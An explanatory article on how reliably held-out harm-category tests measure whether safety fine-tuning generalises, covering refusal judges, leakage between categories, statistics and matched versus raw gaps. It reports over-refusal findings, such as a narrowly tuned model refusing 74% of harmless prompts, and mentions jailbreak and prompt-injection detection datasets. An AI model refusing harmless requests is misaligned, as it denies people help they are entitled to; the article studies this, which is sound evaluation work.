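# How reliable are held-out harm-category tests of safety fine-tuning?

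## What is a held-out harm-category test, and what is it meant to show?

In a held-out harm-category test, researchers sort harmful requests into categories such as fraud, self-harm and malware, train a language model to refuse requests from some categories, and measure how often it refuses requests from a category they left out. If the model refuses the left-out category nearly as often as the others, researchers usually conclude that it has learned something general about harm. If it refuses much less often, they conclude that it has only memorised the kinds of request it saw in training.

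Developers train models on the harm categories they know. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes safety training tasks for every harm category in the policy of the model's developer, Reflection. Users will still send requests that fit none of the categories in such a policy. Developers can't test on a category that nobody has thought of, so the experiment uses a known category, withheld from training, as a substitute.

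### Safety fine-tuning and the refusal rate

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model so that it refuses harmful requests or answers them safely. In the simplest version, trainers pair harmful prompts with refusals, mix these pairs into a larger set of ordinary questions and answers, and adjust the model's weights to make each reply more probable given its prompt. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss. To compute it, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token (roughly, each word) of the target reply, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, then sum over the reply and average over the data.

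Safety fine-tuning does not take much data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs, which was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 harmful queries among 2,000 pairs. That is very little text from which to learn what harm is, so fine-tuning may mostly activate something the model already had.

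The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines. A test can produce tens of thousands of replies, so researchers score them with an automatic judge, a program that labels each reply. The crudest judge looks for stock phrases. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten strings, including "i'm sorry", "i cannot" and "advise against".

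Other judges are language models. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) distinguishes general models that grade replies according to a written prompt from classifiers trained specifically for the job. Llama Guard is one such classifier. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a version of Llama Guard that sorts content by a standard list of hazards. It also describes a judge that the makers of the SORRY-Bench benchmark trained on 2,640 hand-labelled pairs of unsafe prompts and replies.

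These judges measure different things. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), phrase matching and Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies to harmful prompts, a little over one in ten. In 8,917 of those cases, Llama Guard rated the reply safe even though it contained no refusal phrase. One such reply advised the user to be respectful and kind online. This disagreement can distort a held-out category test. If a model answers self-harm prompts with gentle advice and fraud prompts with "I cannot", a phrase list will show a gap between the categories where a safety classifier may show none. The problem grows as developers move away from flat refusals, as OpenAI did in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes training models to give whatever help is safe.

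Broken output can inflate a model's refusal score. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a model that scored high on refusal because it had stopped doing its task and the scoring counted its empty output as refusal.

### Why a random split of prompts shows little

The usual way to test a trained model is to shuffle the prompts, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. In safety fine-tuning, many of the test prompts will then closely resemble training prompts, because harmful prompts often repeat the same request in other words or the same template with a different drug or bank filled in. A model could pass by memorising wordings, by memorising topics (refusing anything about stolen cards, for example) or by recognising harm itself, and the score would look the same in each case.

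In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmful and benign prompts to explain why refusals wear off so easily. In one run, the target reply to every harmful prompt was a fixed refusal. In another, it was a fixed, fluent sentence unrelated to the prompt. Within roughly 100 training steps, the model reproduced either target almost perfectly on both the training prompts and held-out harmful prompts. The model trained on the unrelated sentence had learned to respond to some feature that the harmful prompts shared and the benign ones lacked, which is not the same as learning to be safe. That feature may have been harmfulness, a set of topics or a style of writing. Holding out prompts from the same pool cannot show which, because the test prompts share whatever features the training prompts have.

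Withholding a whole harm category from the training data is meant to rule out the simplest explanations for refusal, which are that the model remembers the wording or the topic of its training prompts. If the data contain no fraud prompts, refusal of fraud has to come from something that fraud shares with the trained categories, or from somewhere other than the fine-tuning. Splitting data by group is already standard practice in some related work. *False Floors* (2026), a study of systems that route requests among language models, splits its data by attack family, semantic category and similar groups, and "never by random splits over templates".

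The held-out category must be absent from the training data, and filtering by label does not guarantee this. In BeaverTails, a widely used data set of harmful prompts, each prompt has one primary label but may overlap with other categories, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). For example, a request for malware that steals personal data belongs under both malware and privacy violation. If it stays in the malware training set, the model has already seen part of the privacy category it is meant to be tested on. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed such overlapping prompts before testing across categories in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*.

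### Three designs

The design closest to the practical worry withholds one harm category and trains on all the rest. It shows only whether a model with that particular training refuses the withheld harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a similar test of a guardrail, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe but doesn't answer them. The experimenters removed four randomly chosen risk topics together from the training data, which came from WildGuardMix, a data set with 16 topics by one count in the paper and 14 by another. On three of the four, the classifier performed about as well as one trained on the full set. The paper takes this as evidence that the classifier "learns higher-level semantic signals" of unsafe behaviour. But this is only one split, and because the experimenters removed all four topics together, it doesn't show how the classifier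 would have performed on any one of them with the other three still in training.

A harsher design trains the model on a single harm category and tests it on a different one, to see whether any of the safety training carries over. Success is impressive because the model has seen only one category, but failure is less informative, since a model trained on the many categories in a normal training set might have passed.

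Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, used this design on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They first tuned it for helpfulness only, which left it giving harmful answers to 92.1% of their test prompts. Then they trained copies on 500 helpfulness examples and 500 safety examples, with all the safety examples from one category. A larger model had written the safe replies under one of four "constitutions", each a statement of ethical principles, so every experiment exists in four versions. The harmful answers changed as follows, with the range across the four constitutions:

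| Safety training data | Category tested | Before | After training on one other category | After broad safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 31.9–44.3% | 7.6–13.8% |
| Illegal activities | Misinformation | 90.7% | 13.3–28.9% | 3.0–24.1% |

For each pair, two language models had screened 700 candidate training prompts for content from the withheld category. They found two such prompts in the harassment set and none in the other, so leakage is unlikely to explain the drop from 97.6%. Del Pinal and colleagues interpret their results as alignment that "transfers rather than being memorized", but they tested only two of the 30 one-way pairs that six categories allow, and they chose those two for semantic distance.

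Transfer can also differ considerably from one test set to the next. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* covers models that locate things in images. Training on direct harm alone raised the refusal rate on a held-out test of social bias to 73.4%. Training on bias alone raised the refusal rate to 78.5% on one test of direct harm, but to only 25.6% on another test set that no version of the training had used.

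Rotation, also called leave-one-category-out, repeats the test so that each category is withheld once. Each training run, together with its withheld category, is a fold, so five categories require five folds and five trained models. Rotation is meant to show how well refusal carries over to an unseen category on average across the list, and how much that varies by category. *LOKI* (2025) used five folds, training on four scam categories each time and testing on the fifth. Its model classifies search queries to find scam websites, and five other scam categories were never used for testing. None of the chat-model studies above uses rotation, possibly in part because each fold requires another training run.

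### Limits of the memorisation reading

Even with unlimited prompts, a flawless judge and no overlap between categories, a held-out harm-category test would give the exact refusal rate on the withheld category but would not show whether the model had memorised its training data.

If a model refuses the withheld category almost as often as the ones it was trained on, it may have learned to do so long before the experiment. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested three publicly released chat models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, before any new tuning. The Llama model failed to refuse 1.5% of the requests, the Qwen model 12.1% and the Mistral model 23.6%. A researcher who fine-tuned that Llama model on ten of the benchmark's categories and tested it on another should expect near-perfect refusal even if the fine-tuning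 taught it nothing. Conventional safety fine-tuning can even make a model less safe, as *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found with a Qwen model it describes as "already safe due to extensive pre-training".

One remedy is to start with a model that has had no safety training. Si and colleagues fine-tuned only pretrained models to keep the effects of earlier post-training out of their results, and Del Pinal and colleagues' helpfulness-only Mistral serves the same purpose. This doesn't remove the effects of pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text that includes laws, warnings and people declining to help with crimes.

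Del Pinal and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, the "persona selection" hypothesis. On this view, a model learns many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning picks one and refines it. If they are right, fine-tuning on 500 harassment examples selected a character who already objected to both harassment and chemical weapons. It did not teach the model about chemical weapons, or perhaps even about harm. That would be good for safety, but it is different from the claim that the model learned a general concept of harm from its fine-tuning data.

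Orgad and colleagues found some evidence that different harms have a common basis inside the model, which is a plausible mechanism for transfer between categories. In tests across five categories of HEx-PHI, they set to zero the weights that contributed most to harmful answers in one category, and harmful answers fell in other categories too. But the weights behind harmful answers were cleanly separate from those behind ordinary abilities mainly in models that had already had alignment training, so the model's history is again part of the explanation.

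The model may also have started refusing nearly everything. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse one narrow kind of request, political persuasion. Unsafe answers on three broad benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, which looks like strong transfer. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, up from 2%. A held-out category test without harmless prompts would have missed this increase. López-Ávila and colleagues say they cannot separate the safety gain from the rise in false refusals.

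A large drop does not prove memorisation either. Memorisation usually means storing particular training examples. A model that refuses every new fraud request, however it is worded, but still answers malware requests has learned a narrow rule rather than memorised its fraud prompts. Sometimes a narrow rule is the aim. For example, López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model that refuses political manipulation but still answers questions about the same election.

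The drop may also predate the fine-tuning, if earlier training covered the trained categories better than the withheld one. The raw gap, which is the trained categories' refusal rate minus the withheld category's, includes both this earlier difference and the effect of withholding. The matched gap removes the difference between categories by comparing the same category when it is trained on and when it is withheld. Both gaps will be small, though, if the model already refused almost everything before fine-tuning.

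A good measurement can support a claim about whether refusal transferred to the held-out category. Explaining that result as general learning or memorisation requires other evidence.

### How few categories there are

Even the modest claim about transfer rests on a small number of harm categories. HarmBench, a common benchmark, has seven. Del Pinal and colleagues used six of them and dropped copyright because even their broadly trained models did badly on it. HEx-PHI has 11 categories and BeaverTails has 14, according to *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026). SORRY-Bench has 44, by the count in *RACC* (2026), but it has only a little over 400 prompts, or about ten per category.

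Three statistical terms describe what can be concluded from so few units, and coin tosses can illustrate them. If five people each toss a coin ten times and get 6, 3, 5, 7 and 4 heads, the average is 5. If they repeated the tosses, the average would probably differ slightly. The standard error is the typical difference between an average like this and the one that endless tossing would give.

It can be estimated from the spread of the five counts, which differ from 5 by 1, −2, 0, 2 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 10. Dividing by 4 gives 2.5, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 1.58 heads. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 5, for the five people, gives a standard error of 0.71.

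The divisor was 4, although there were five people, because differences from an average always add up to zero, so anyone who knows four of them can work out the fifth. The five counts therefore hold only four independent pieces of information about spread, which statisticians call degrees of freedom.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. With hundreds of people, the interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only five, the estimate of spread is less reliable, so the multiplier rises to 2.78, the value for four degrees of freedom. The interval then runs from about 3.0 to 7.0 heads, instead of the 3.6 to 6.4 that the large-sample multiplier would give.

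A rotated test withholds each category in turn. With five categories, it gives five results and therefore four degrees of freedom for estimating how much transfer varies between categories, however many prompts each category contains. Del Pinal and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling the prompts within a category. Those intervals show how much the result for chemical and biological requests might change with other prompts of the same kind, but not how much it might change with a different withheld category. A study that withholds only one category has one result and zero degrees of freedom, so it cannot estimate the variation between categories.

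## Why does the result depend on which category is withheld?

Suppose two teams fine-tune the same model on the same list of harms. One withholds fraud and finds that refusal barely falls. The other withholds privacy violations and finds a steep fall. Neither team need have made a mistake, because the true gap can differ from one category to the next. Some of the difference may also be chance. A simple model keeps the two apart:

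*gap for category c = average gap + category deviation + prompt noise + training-run noise*

A category's true gap is the gap a researcher would find with unlimited test prompts and unlimited repeats of the training. The average gap is the mean of the true gaps over every category on the list. The category deviation is category c's true gap minus that mean, so it is positive if withholding c reduces refusal more than average. The between-category spread is the standard deviation of the true gaps, and more prompts or training runs will not shrink it.

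Prompt noise is the error that comes from testing a finite number of prompts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took 982 harmful test prompts from Aegis 2.0, a labelled safety data set, and only 38 of them were labelled as suicide and self-harm. If a model would refuse 80% of all such requests, the refusal rate measured on 38 of them has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. A gap is the difference between two refusal rates, so an error in either rate can affect it.

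Training-run noise is the error that comes from judging a training recipe by a single model. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on ordinary instructions, using three seeds, and scored the harmfulness of the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. The models averaged between 0.20 and 0.30, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.016 to 0.040. Harmfulness is a different measure from refusal, but a similar variation in refusal rates, of two to four percentage points, would be enough to hide a small gap.

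The category deviation is the part of the result that depends on which category is withheld. It also depends on the model, the judge and the training data, so it isn't a fixed property of the category.

### Harms that a model refuses less in any case

Models refuse some categories less often even after training on them directly. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, safety fine-tuning raised refusal to over 95% in most categories, but the lowest rates were near 86%. On a test that sorted requests by the target of the harm, most of the remaining failures to refuse involved harm to robots and property. If a researcher withheld a category that reaches only 86% with full training and compared it with categories at 95%, the raw gap would be about nine points even if withholding had no effect. The matched gap largely avoids this problem.

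Some requests on these lists are also barely harmful. CatQA, the taxonomy behind *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, has 11 categories, which include child abuse but also tailored financial advice and political campaigning, including lobbying and activism. A sample "harmful" prompt in the financial category asks for a plan to move all of someone's savings into one meme stock. Many developers would not want a model to refuse such financial and political requests, and a low refusal rate on them could simply reflect that.

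A judge that detects refusals by matching phrases can also create differences between categories, because the style of refusals varies by category. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted refusals by style and found the most caring style, with the most empathy and apology, in replies about suicide and self-harm. Refusals of requests about sex crimes expressed solidarity or empathy 23% of the time, compared with 8% for hate. The size of the differences created by phrase matching may also change from one generation of models to the next, because styles change over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%.

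### Relatives left in the training data

A model can handle a withheld category more easily if its training data still contain similar material. CatQA lists identity theft, phishing and scamming under fraud and deception, but it puts financial fraud, employment scams and investment scams under economic harm. A model trained on everything except fraud and deception would therefore still have seen many examples of fraud. No other category overlaps with political campaigning in this way, so a model trained without it would have seen less related material.

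There is some evidence that a safety-tuned model can refuse a new request partly because it resembles a training prompt. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), took harmless fragments of harmful training prompts and rephrased them in stages, moving further from the original wording each time. The safety-tuned models refused less often as the wording moved further from the original. Because the fragments were harmless, the result doesn't show how refusal of harmful requests declines as they become less similar to the training prompts.

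A more varied training set is more likely to include a category similar to the withheld one. *SafeSwitch* (2025) trained the component that produces refusals on one of two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench or TrustLLM, and then tested it on kinds of request that were not in its training data. Training on SORRY-Bench generalized better, which the paper attributes to that benchmark's wider variety of harmful requests. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so variety is only the most likely explanation.

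### Overlapping labels and different taxonomies

Prompts that carry several labels can leak the withheld category into the training data. This shrinks the gap, especially for categories that overlap heavily with others, probably including privacy violation.

Orgad and colleagues tried to keep such prompts out of their search for shared weights. They used a language model to give each prompt every label that applied, kept prompts that belonged to one category but not to the test category, and checked the result by hand. They also removed test prompts that belonged to both categories. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 prompts remained for finding the weights, because using smaller sets often damaged the model's general abilities.

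The same cleaning would make a refusal test more accurate, but it has side effects. Each fold loses a different number of training prompts, so the folds no longer differ only in which category is missing. Cleaning also narrows the category being tested. If the experimenters remove every privacy prompt that also involves malware or fraud, the remaining privacy prompts may be unusually mild or unusually hard to recognise.

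Even without leakage, "one category" has no standard size. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) counts 13 harm categories in WildGuardMix, fewer than either count in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. It counts 14 in Aegis 2.0, the same number as in BeaverTails. Datasets can also divide harms differently, even when they have the same number of categories. Aegis has a category for suicide and self-harm, while CatQA puts self-harm under physical harm, along with assault and weapon making. A researcher using Aegis can therefore withhold self-harm alone, but one using CatQA has to withhold it together with four other topics. Even then, some weapons content stays in the training data, because CatQA also lists weapons under illegal activity.

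Withholding a broad category tends to remove closely related examples from the training data as well, while withholding a narrow one leaves them in. The same model could therefore show a small gap under a fine taxonomy and a large gap under a coarse one.

### How much a relative can be worth

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which tested classifiers that flag malicious prompts. The experiment has the same design as a held-out category test and covers 18 data sets and about 105,000 prompts. However, Fomin did not fine-tune any chat model to refuse requests, so the results are not about refusal.

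Each classifier was a logistic regression that took a language model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and estimated the probability that the prompt was malicious. Fomin merged one small data set into another, leaving 17, and withheld them one at a time. A second version of the experiment withheld all the data sets of one category together. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

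| Category | Accuracy, withholding one data set at a time | Accuracy, withholding the whole category |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks, which try to get round safety training (2 data sets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads (3 data sets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts (5 data sets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

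In the first column, the classifier tested on AdvBench had trained on HarmBench, and vice versa. In the second column, neither data set was in the training data. The fall of 26.5 points is therefore roughly how much training on a closely related data set helped. Fomin attributes this to AdvBench and HarmBench lying close together in the model's activations, with an average similarity of 0.625, compared with 0.550 between categories. A search for duplicates found no malicious prompt in more than one data set, so copied prompts can't account for the effect. Fomin's explanation is plausible, but the comparison gives similarities only for the harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the jailbreak data sets were less alike.

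The two smallest falls are not reliable to the decimal place. Elsewhere the paper reports 66.7% for indirect injections under what appears to be the same one-at-a-time test, and the two figures differ by several times the 0.7-point fall. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Accuracy on one of the three injection data sets rose by 9.9 points when the other two were removed from the training data, apparently because they had been misleading the classifier.

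Training on a similar data set did not guarantee success either. When AdvBench and HarmBench were each withheld with the other still in training, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. A researcher testing generalisation to harmful requests would therefore have reported success with AdvBench and failure with HarmBench. Fomin found more variation within categories than between them. The result also depended on the model. Accuracy on the InjecAgent data set was 98.9% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with those from Qwen-3.5-2B.

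Part of the variation probably comes from style. A separate classifier using the same kind of activations could identify which data set a prompt came from 89.1% of the time. If researchers assemble a harm taxonomy from several benchmarks, withholding a category may also withhold a benchmark's typical length, format and phrasing. Fomin tried seven standard remedies for such differences, and they changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

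For six data sets, Fomin also measured accuracy in two ways: on a normal test split after training on other prompts from the same data set, and with the whole data set withheld from training. The gaps between the two were 1.2, 2.5, 16.6, 18.0, 20.1 and 25.4 points. These are close to matched gaps, although the two accuracy figures come from different samples of prompts. Someone who withheld only the first data set would have concluded that the classifier generalised almost perfectly.

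### What a pooled figure hides

Fomin's headline result is an AUC of 0.912 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.915), calculated by pooling the predictions for every withheld data set. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from all the data sets, gave 0.996. Across four language models, the pooled AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than the cross-validated one.

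The AUC interval is narrow because it accounts only for the variation from drawing different prompts from the same data sets. Among the withheld data sets, accuracy ranged from 42.8% to 98.9% on the six that contain only malicious prompts, and reached 99.6% on one benign data set. The width of the AUC interval can't be compared directly with this spread, because AUC depends on how the classifier ranks prompts, while accuracy depends on its decisions at a fixed cut-off.

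A fairer comparison uses accuracy throughout. The 17 accuracies in Fomin's table have a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of about 16 points. If we treat only the prompts as a random sample, the 95% interval for that mean is about ±0.5 points. If we treat the data sets as a random sample too, it is about ±8.4 points, or roughly 72% to 89%.

Even that range is too optimistic, because five of the data sets contain only benign prompts, which are easier. The six data sets with only malicious prompts average 73.2%, and an interval calculated the same way runs from about 51% to 95%. Six is also closer to the number of categories in a typical refusal test.

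Nearly all of this spread is real variation between data sets. Fomin's classifiers have no training-run noise, because this kind of logistic regression gives the same result every time on the same data. Prompt noise is small, with the largest standard error about 2.5 points, for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. A fine-tuned chat model tested on 40 prompts per category would have much more of both kinds of noise.

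### What different harms share inside a model

Recent studies of model internals suggest that models recognise and refuse different harms through partly shared and partly separate mechanisms. If so, the more mechanisms a withheld category shares with the categories used in training, the less withholding it should reduce refusal. However, none of the studies described below tested this by withholding a category from safety training and then measuring refusal.

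In many of these studies, researchers average a model's activations over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, which they can add to the model's activations on a new prompt to see whether its behaviour changes. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

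In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, and the other five included refusals of vague requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, although the safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

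Yet adding any of the six safety and policy directions raised refusal of harmful test prompts to between 93% and 100% in all three models. The 200 test prompts had been chosen so that each unaltered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. For example, one direction led to moral judgements and another to disclaimers. Joad and colleagues also found that many kinds of refusal share a small core of internal features, alongside a longer tail of features specific to a style or subject.

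A common core would help refusal transfer to a withheld category. But the same intervention made the models refuse between 97% and 100% of the benign prompts. The result shows that different kinds of refusal can work through a common mechanism, but not that the mechanism would switch on for a new harm and stay off for a harmless question, which is what a held-out test is meant to measure.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* examined what is left of each category's harm signal after the common part is removed. For each of CatQA's 11 categories, the experimenters wrote 100 pairs of prompts that matched in topic and form but differed in intent, such as a plan for growing cannabis secretly indoors and one for growing heirloom tomatoes. They computed a harm direction for each category and subtracted the part along a general harm direction. Then they added the remainder to harmless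 prompts in three models and asked whether the prompt could cause harm.

For hate, harassment and violence, and for adult content, the remainder made harmless prompts look much more harmful to the models. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation. It was weak or close to zero for the other five categories, including malware and fraud. The order of the categories by size of effect was very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 is an identical order.

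Fraud and malware might transfer well from other training because nearly all of their harm signal is the general one, while hate and adult content might lose more when withheld. Refusal may not follow this pattern. The category-specific directions could also make models refuse harmless prompts, but in Qwen, the direction for hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 points and produced refusals 1.0% of the time, while the direction for illegal activity raised those judgements by 5.1 points and produced refusals 7.1% of the time. The models also agreed less about the order of the categories for refusal, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80, so a category that transfers well in one model may not do so in another.

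Weaker evidence suggests which harms may be related. Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for seven BeaverTails categories through the training of Olmo 3 7B. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected their post under its rule against text written with language models. The directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime, and violence formed a fairly tight cluster, while privacy was separate. If that holds up, withholding privacy would be a harder test than withholding financial crime.

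But the same arrangement was already visible before the model had learned anything, so some of it must come from shared words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* supports this with its finding that a simple classifier could separate ten Aegis categories with an average AUC of 0.903 at the model's first block, and that deeper layers improved on this only moderately. Two categories may look related because their prompts use similar words, and transfer between them would then be weak evidence that a model had learned about harm.

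A model can also recognise a harmful request without refusing it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three code models after fine-tuning on harmful data had removed most of their refusals. Classifiers applied to the later layers could still separate harmful from benign requests with an AUC above 0.97, yet harmful requests succeeded about 97% to 98% of the time. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that they could impair either refusal or the production of harmful content while leaving the other largely intact. The weights that several harms share in their work therefore explain how models produce harmful answers, but may not explain how models refuse.

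What refusal depends on may differ from model to model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended on a harm signal in two of them, with causal evidence for only one. In a third it depended on broader moral content, and the fourth was unclear. If refusal depends on a harm signal, a withheld category can trigger refusal through whatever signal it shares with the training categories. If refusal depends on broader moral content, the model might do well when hate is withheld but badly when malware is, because malware requests can look like ordinary programming tasks.

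## What should the withheld category be compared with?

Suppose a model refuses 74% of harassment requests after safety fine-tuning on every category except harassment. That rate looks poor if the same model refuses 94% of requests in the other categories. It looks ordinary if a model also trained on harassment refuses only 80% of harassment requests, and impressive if the model refused 5% before any safety fine-tuning.

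### The raw gap and the matched gap

For a withheld category c, the two gaps are:

*raw gap = average refusal rate on the trained categories − refusal rate on c*, both in the model trained without c

*matched gap = refusal rate on c in a model trained on every category − refusal rate on c in the model trained without c*

The raw gap compares different prompts in one model. The matched gap compares the same prompts in two models.

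The numbers in the following table are invented. In this example, a researcher fine-tunes one model on all five categories and five more on four categories each, omitting a different category each time.

| Category | Test prompts | Refusal when trained on | Refusal when withheld | Matched gap (points) | Raw gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 200 | 92% | 84% | 8 | 6.75 |
| Fraud | 100 | 95% | 93% | 2 | −3 |
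| Harassment | 50 | 80% | 74% | 6 | 19.75 |
| Weapons | 50 | 98% | 96% | 2 | −6.75 |
| Self-harm | 50 | 90% | 68% | 22 | 23.25 |

Using the raw gaps assumes that withholding one category leaves refusal of the other four unchanged. The gaps also count the four trained categories equally, and weighting them by number of prompts would change the gaps.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for harassment. The model trained without it refuses 92% of cybercrime requests, 95% of fraud, 98% of weapons and 90% of self-harm, an average of 93.75%. It refuses 74% of harassment requests, so the raw gap is 19.75 points, almost as large as for self-harm. But a model that trained on harassment refuses only 80% of the same requests. Withholding harassment therefore lowered its refusal rate by 6 points, slightly less than the average drop across categories. The other 13.75 points arise because this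 model refuses harassment less often than other harms even with full training.

For weapons requests, by contrast, the raw gap understates the damage. Withholding them lowered their refusal rate by 2 points, but the model still refused them more often than the trained categories. The raw gap is therefore negative, which could suggest that withholding them did no damage. For self-harm, the two gaps are nearly equal because the fully trained model refuses self-harm requests about as often as it refuses everything else.

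Each raw gap is the sum of two parts:

*raw gap = (average trained rate of the other categories − trained rate of c) + matched gap*

The part in brackets is the difference in difficulty. In the invented data it is −1.25 points for cybercrime, −5 for fraud, 13.75 for harassment, −8.75 for weapons and 1.25 for self-harm. These differences always add up to zero when every category is withheld in turn and counts equally, so the raw and matched gaps both average 8.0 points. The standard deviation is 13.3 points for the raw gaps and 8.2 for the matched ones. A researcher who rotated through all five categories and used raw gaps would therefore get the right average but exaggerate how much the effect of withholding varies. A researcher who withheld only harassment would report a drop of about 20 points when the effect of withholding it was 6 points.

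The averages agree only if refusal rates in the other categories don't change. If withholding fraud also makes the model refuse fewer cybercrime requests, the trained categories' average falls and the raw gap for fraud shrinks, even though the model has become worse overall. The matched gap for fraud stays the same.

### How much difficulty matters in real data

The same problem arises in other areas of machine learning. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten data sets for testing models on unfamiliar data, gives the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. The model is trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads are harder to pick out, and the model would do worse even if it had trained on those fields. The benchmark therefore uses a version of the matched gap where it can.

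One of its data sets shows that the raw gap can also be too small. The task is to use a microscope image to identify which genetic treatment a cell received. Accuracy was 35.9% on new images from the laboratory experiments used in training and 29.9% on images from other experiments, a raw gap of 6.0 points. When the experimenters moved some images from the other experiments into training, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 39.8%, so the matched gap was 9.9 points. The two gaps differed mainly because the test images from the training experiments included slightly more of a cell type that the model classified poorly.

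*WILDS* accepts a raw gap for some data sets, such as one of computer code from many repositories. When many repositories are split at random, the trained and withheld ones should be about equally difficult. That can't be assumed with five to fifteen harm categories. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three chat models, whose refusals had been removed, on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They withheld no category, yet after standard training the rate of harmful replies, pooled across the models, ranged from zero for child sexual abuse to 43.5% for political campaigning. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the range. Child sexual abuse made up only 0.9% of the training prompts, while illegal activity made up 26.1% and still drew harmful replies 21.6% of the time.

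The choice of gap can also change which training method looks best. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on illegal activities alone and tested them on misinformation, once for each of their four constitutions. Their broadly trained models supply the matched comparison. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful answers, and the gaps follow from them:

| Constitution | Illegal activities, trained on | Misinformation, withheld | Misinformation, broad training | Raw gap | Matched gap |
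|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological (duties) | 9.8 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| Virtuous (good character) | 7.2 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Subordinate (deference to humans) | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 | 15.3 | 4.8 |
| Consequentialist (outcomes) | 8.3 | 24.4 | 5.2 | 16.1 | 19.2 |

The deontological constitution transfers best by raw gap but ranks third by matched gap, while the subordinate constitution moves from third to first. The subordinate model's matched gap is small because the model still gave harmful answers to 24.1% of misinformation requests after broad training. It is also the least safe of the four models on misinformation when that category is withheld from training, so a small matched gap is not evidence that a model is safe.

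These matched gaps differ slightly from those in the invented table. The comparison models were trained on a broad mixture of harms and the tested models on only one, so the gap measures the full loss from narrow training, including the loss from leaving out every other harm in the mixture.

### A precedent in research on memorisation

The matched gap resembles a standard measure of memorisation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this definition for a training example i:

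*memorisation of i = probability of a correct answer on i after training with i − probability of a correct answer on i after training without i*

The probabilities are averages over repeated training runs. If a model labels a photograph correctly only when that photograph was in its training data, the score is close to 1. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image models in scientific fields, uses this definition but removes only the hardest 5% of training examples, because retraining without each example in turn would take too many runs.

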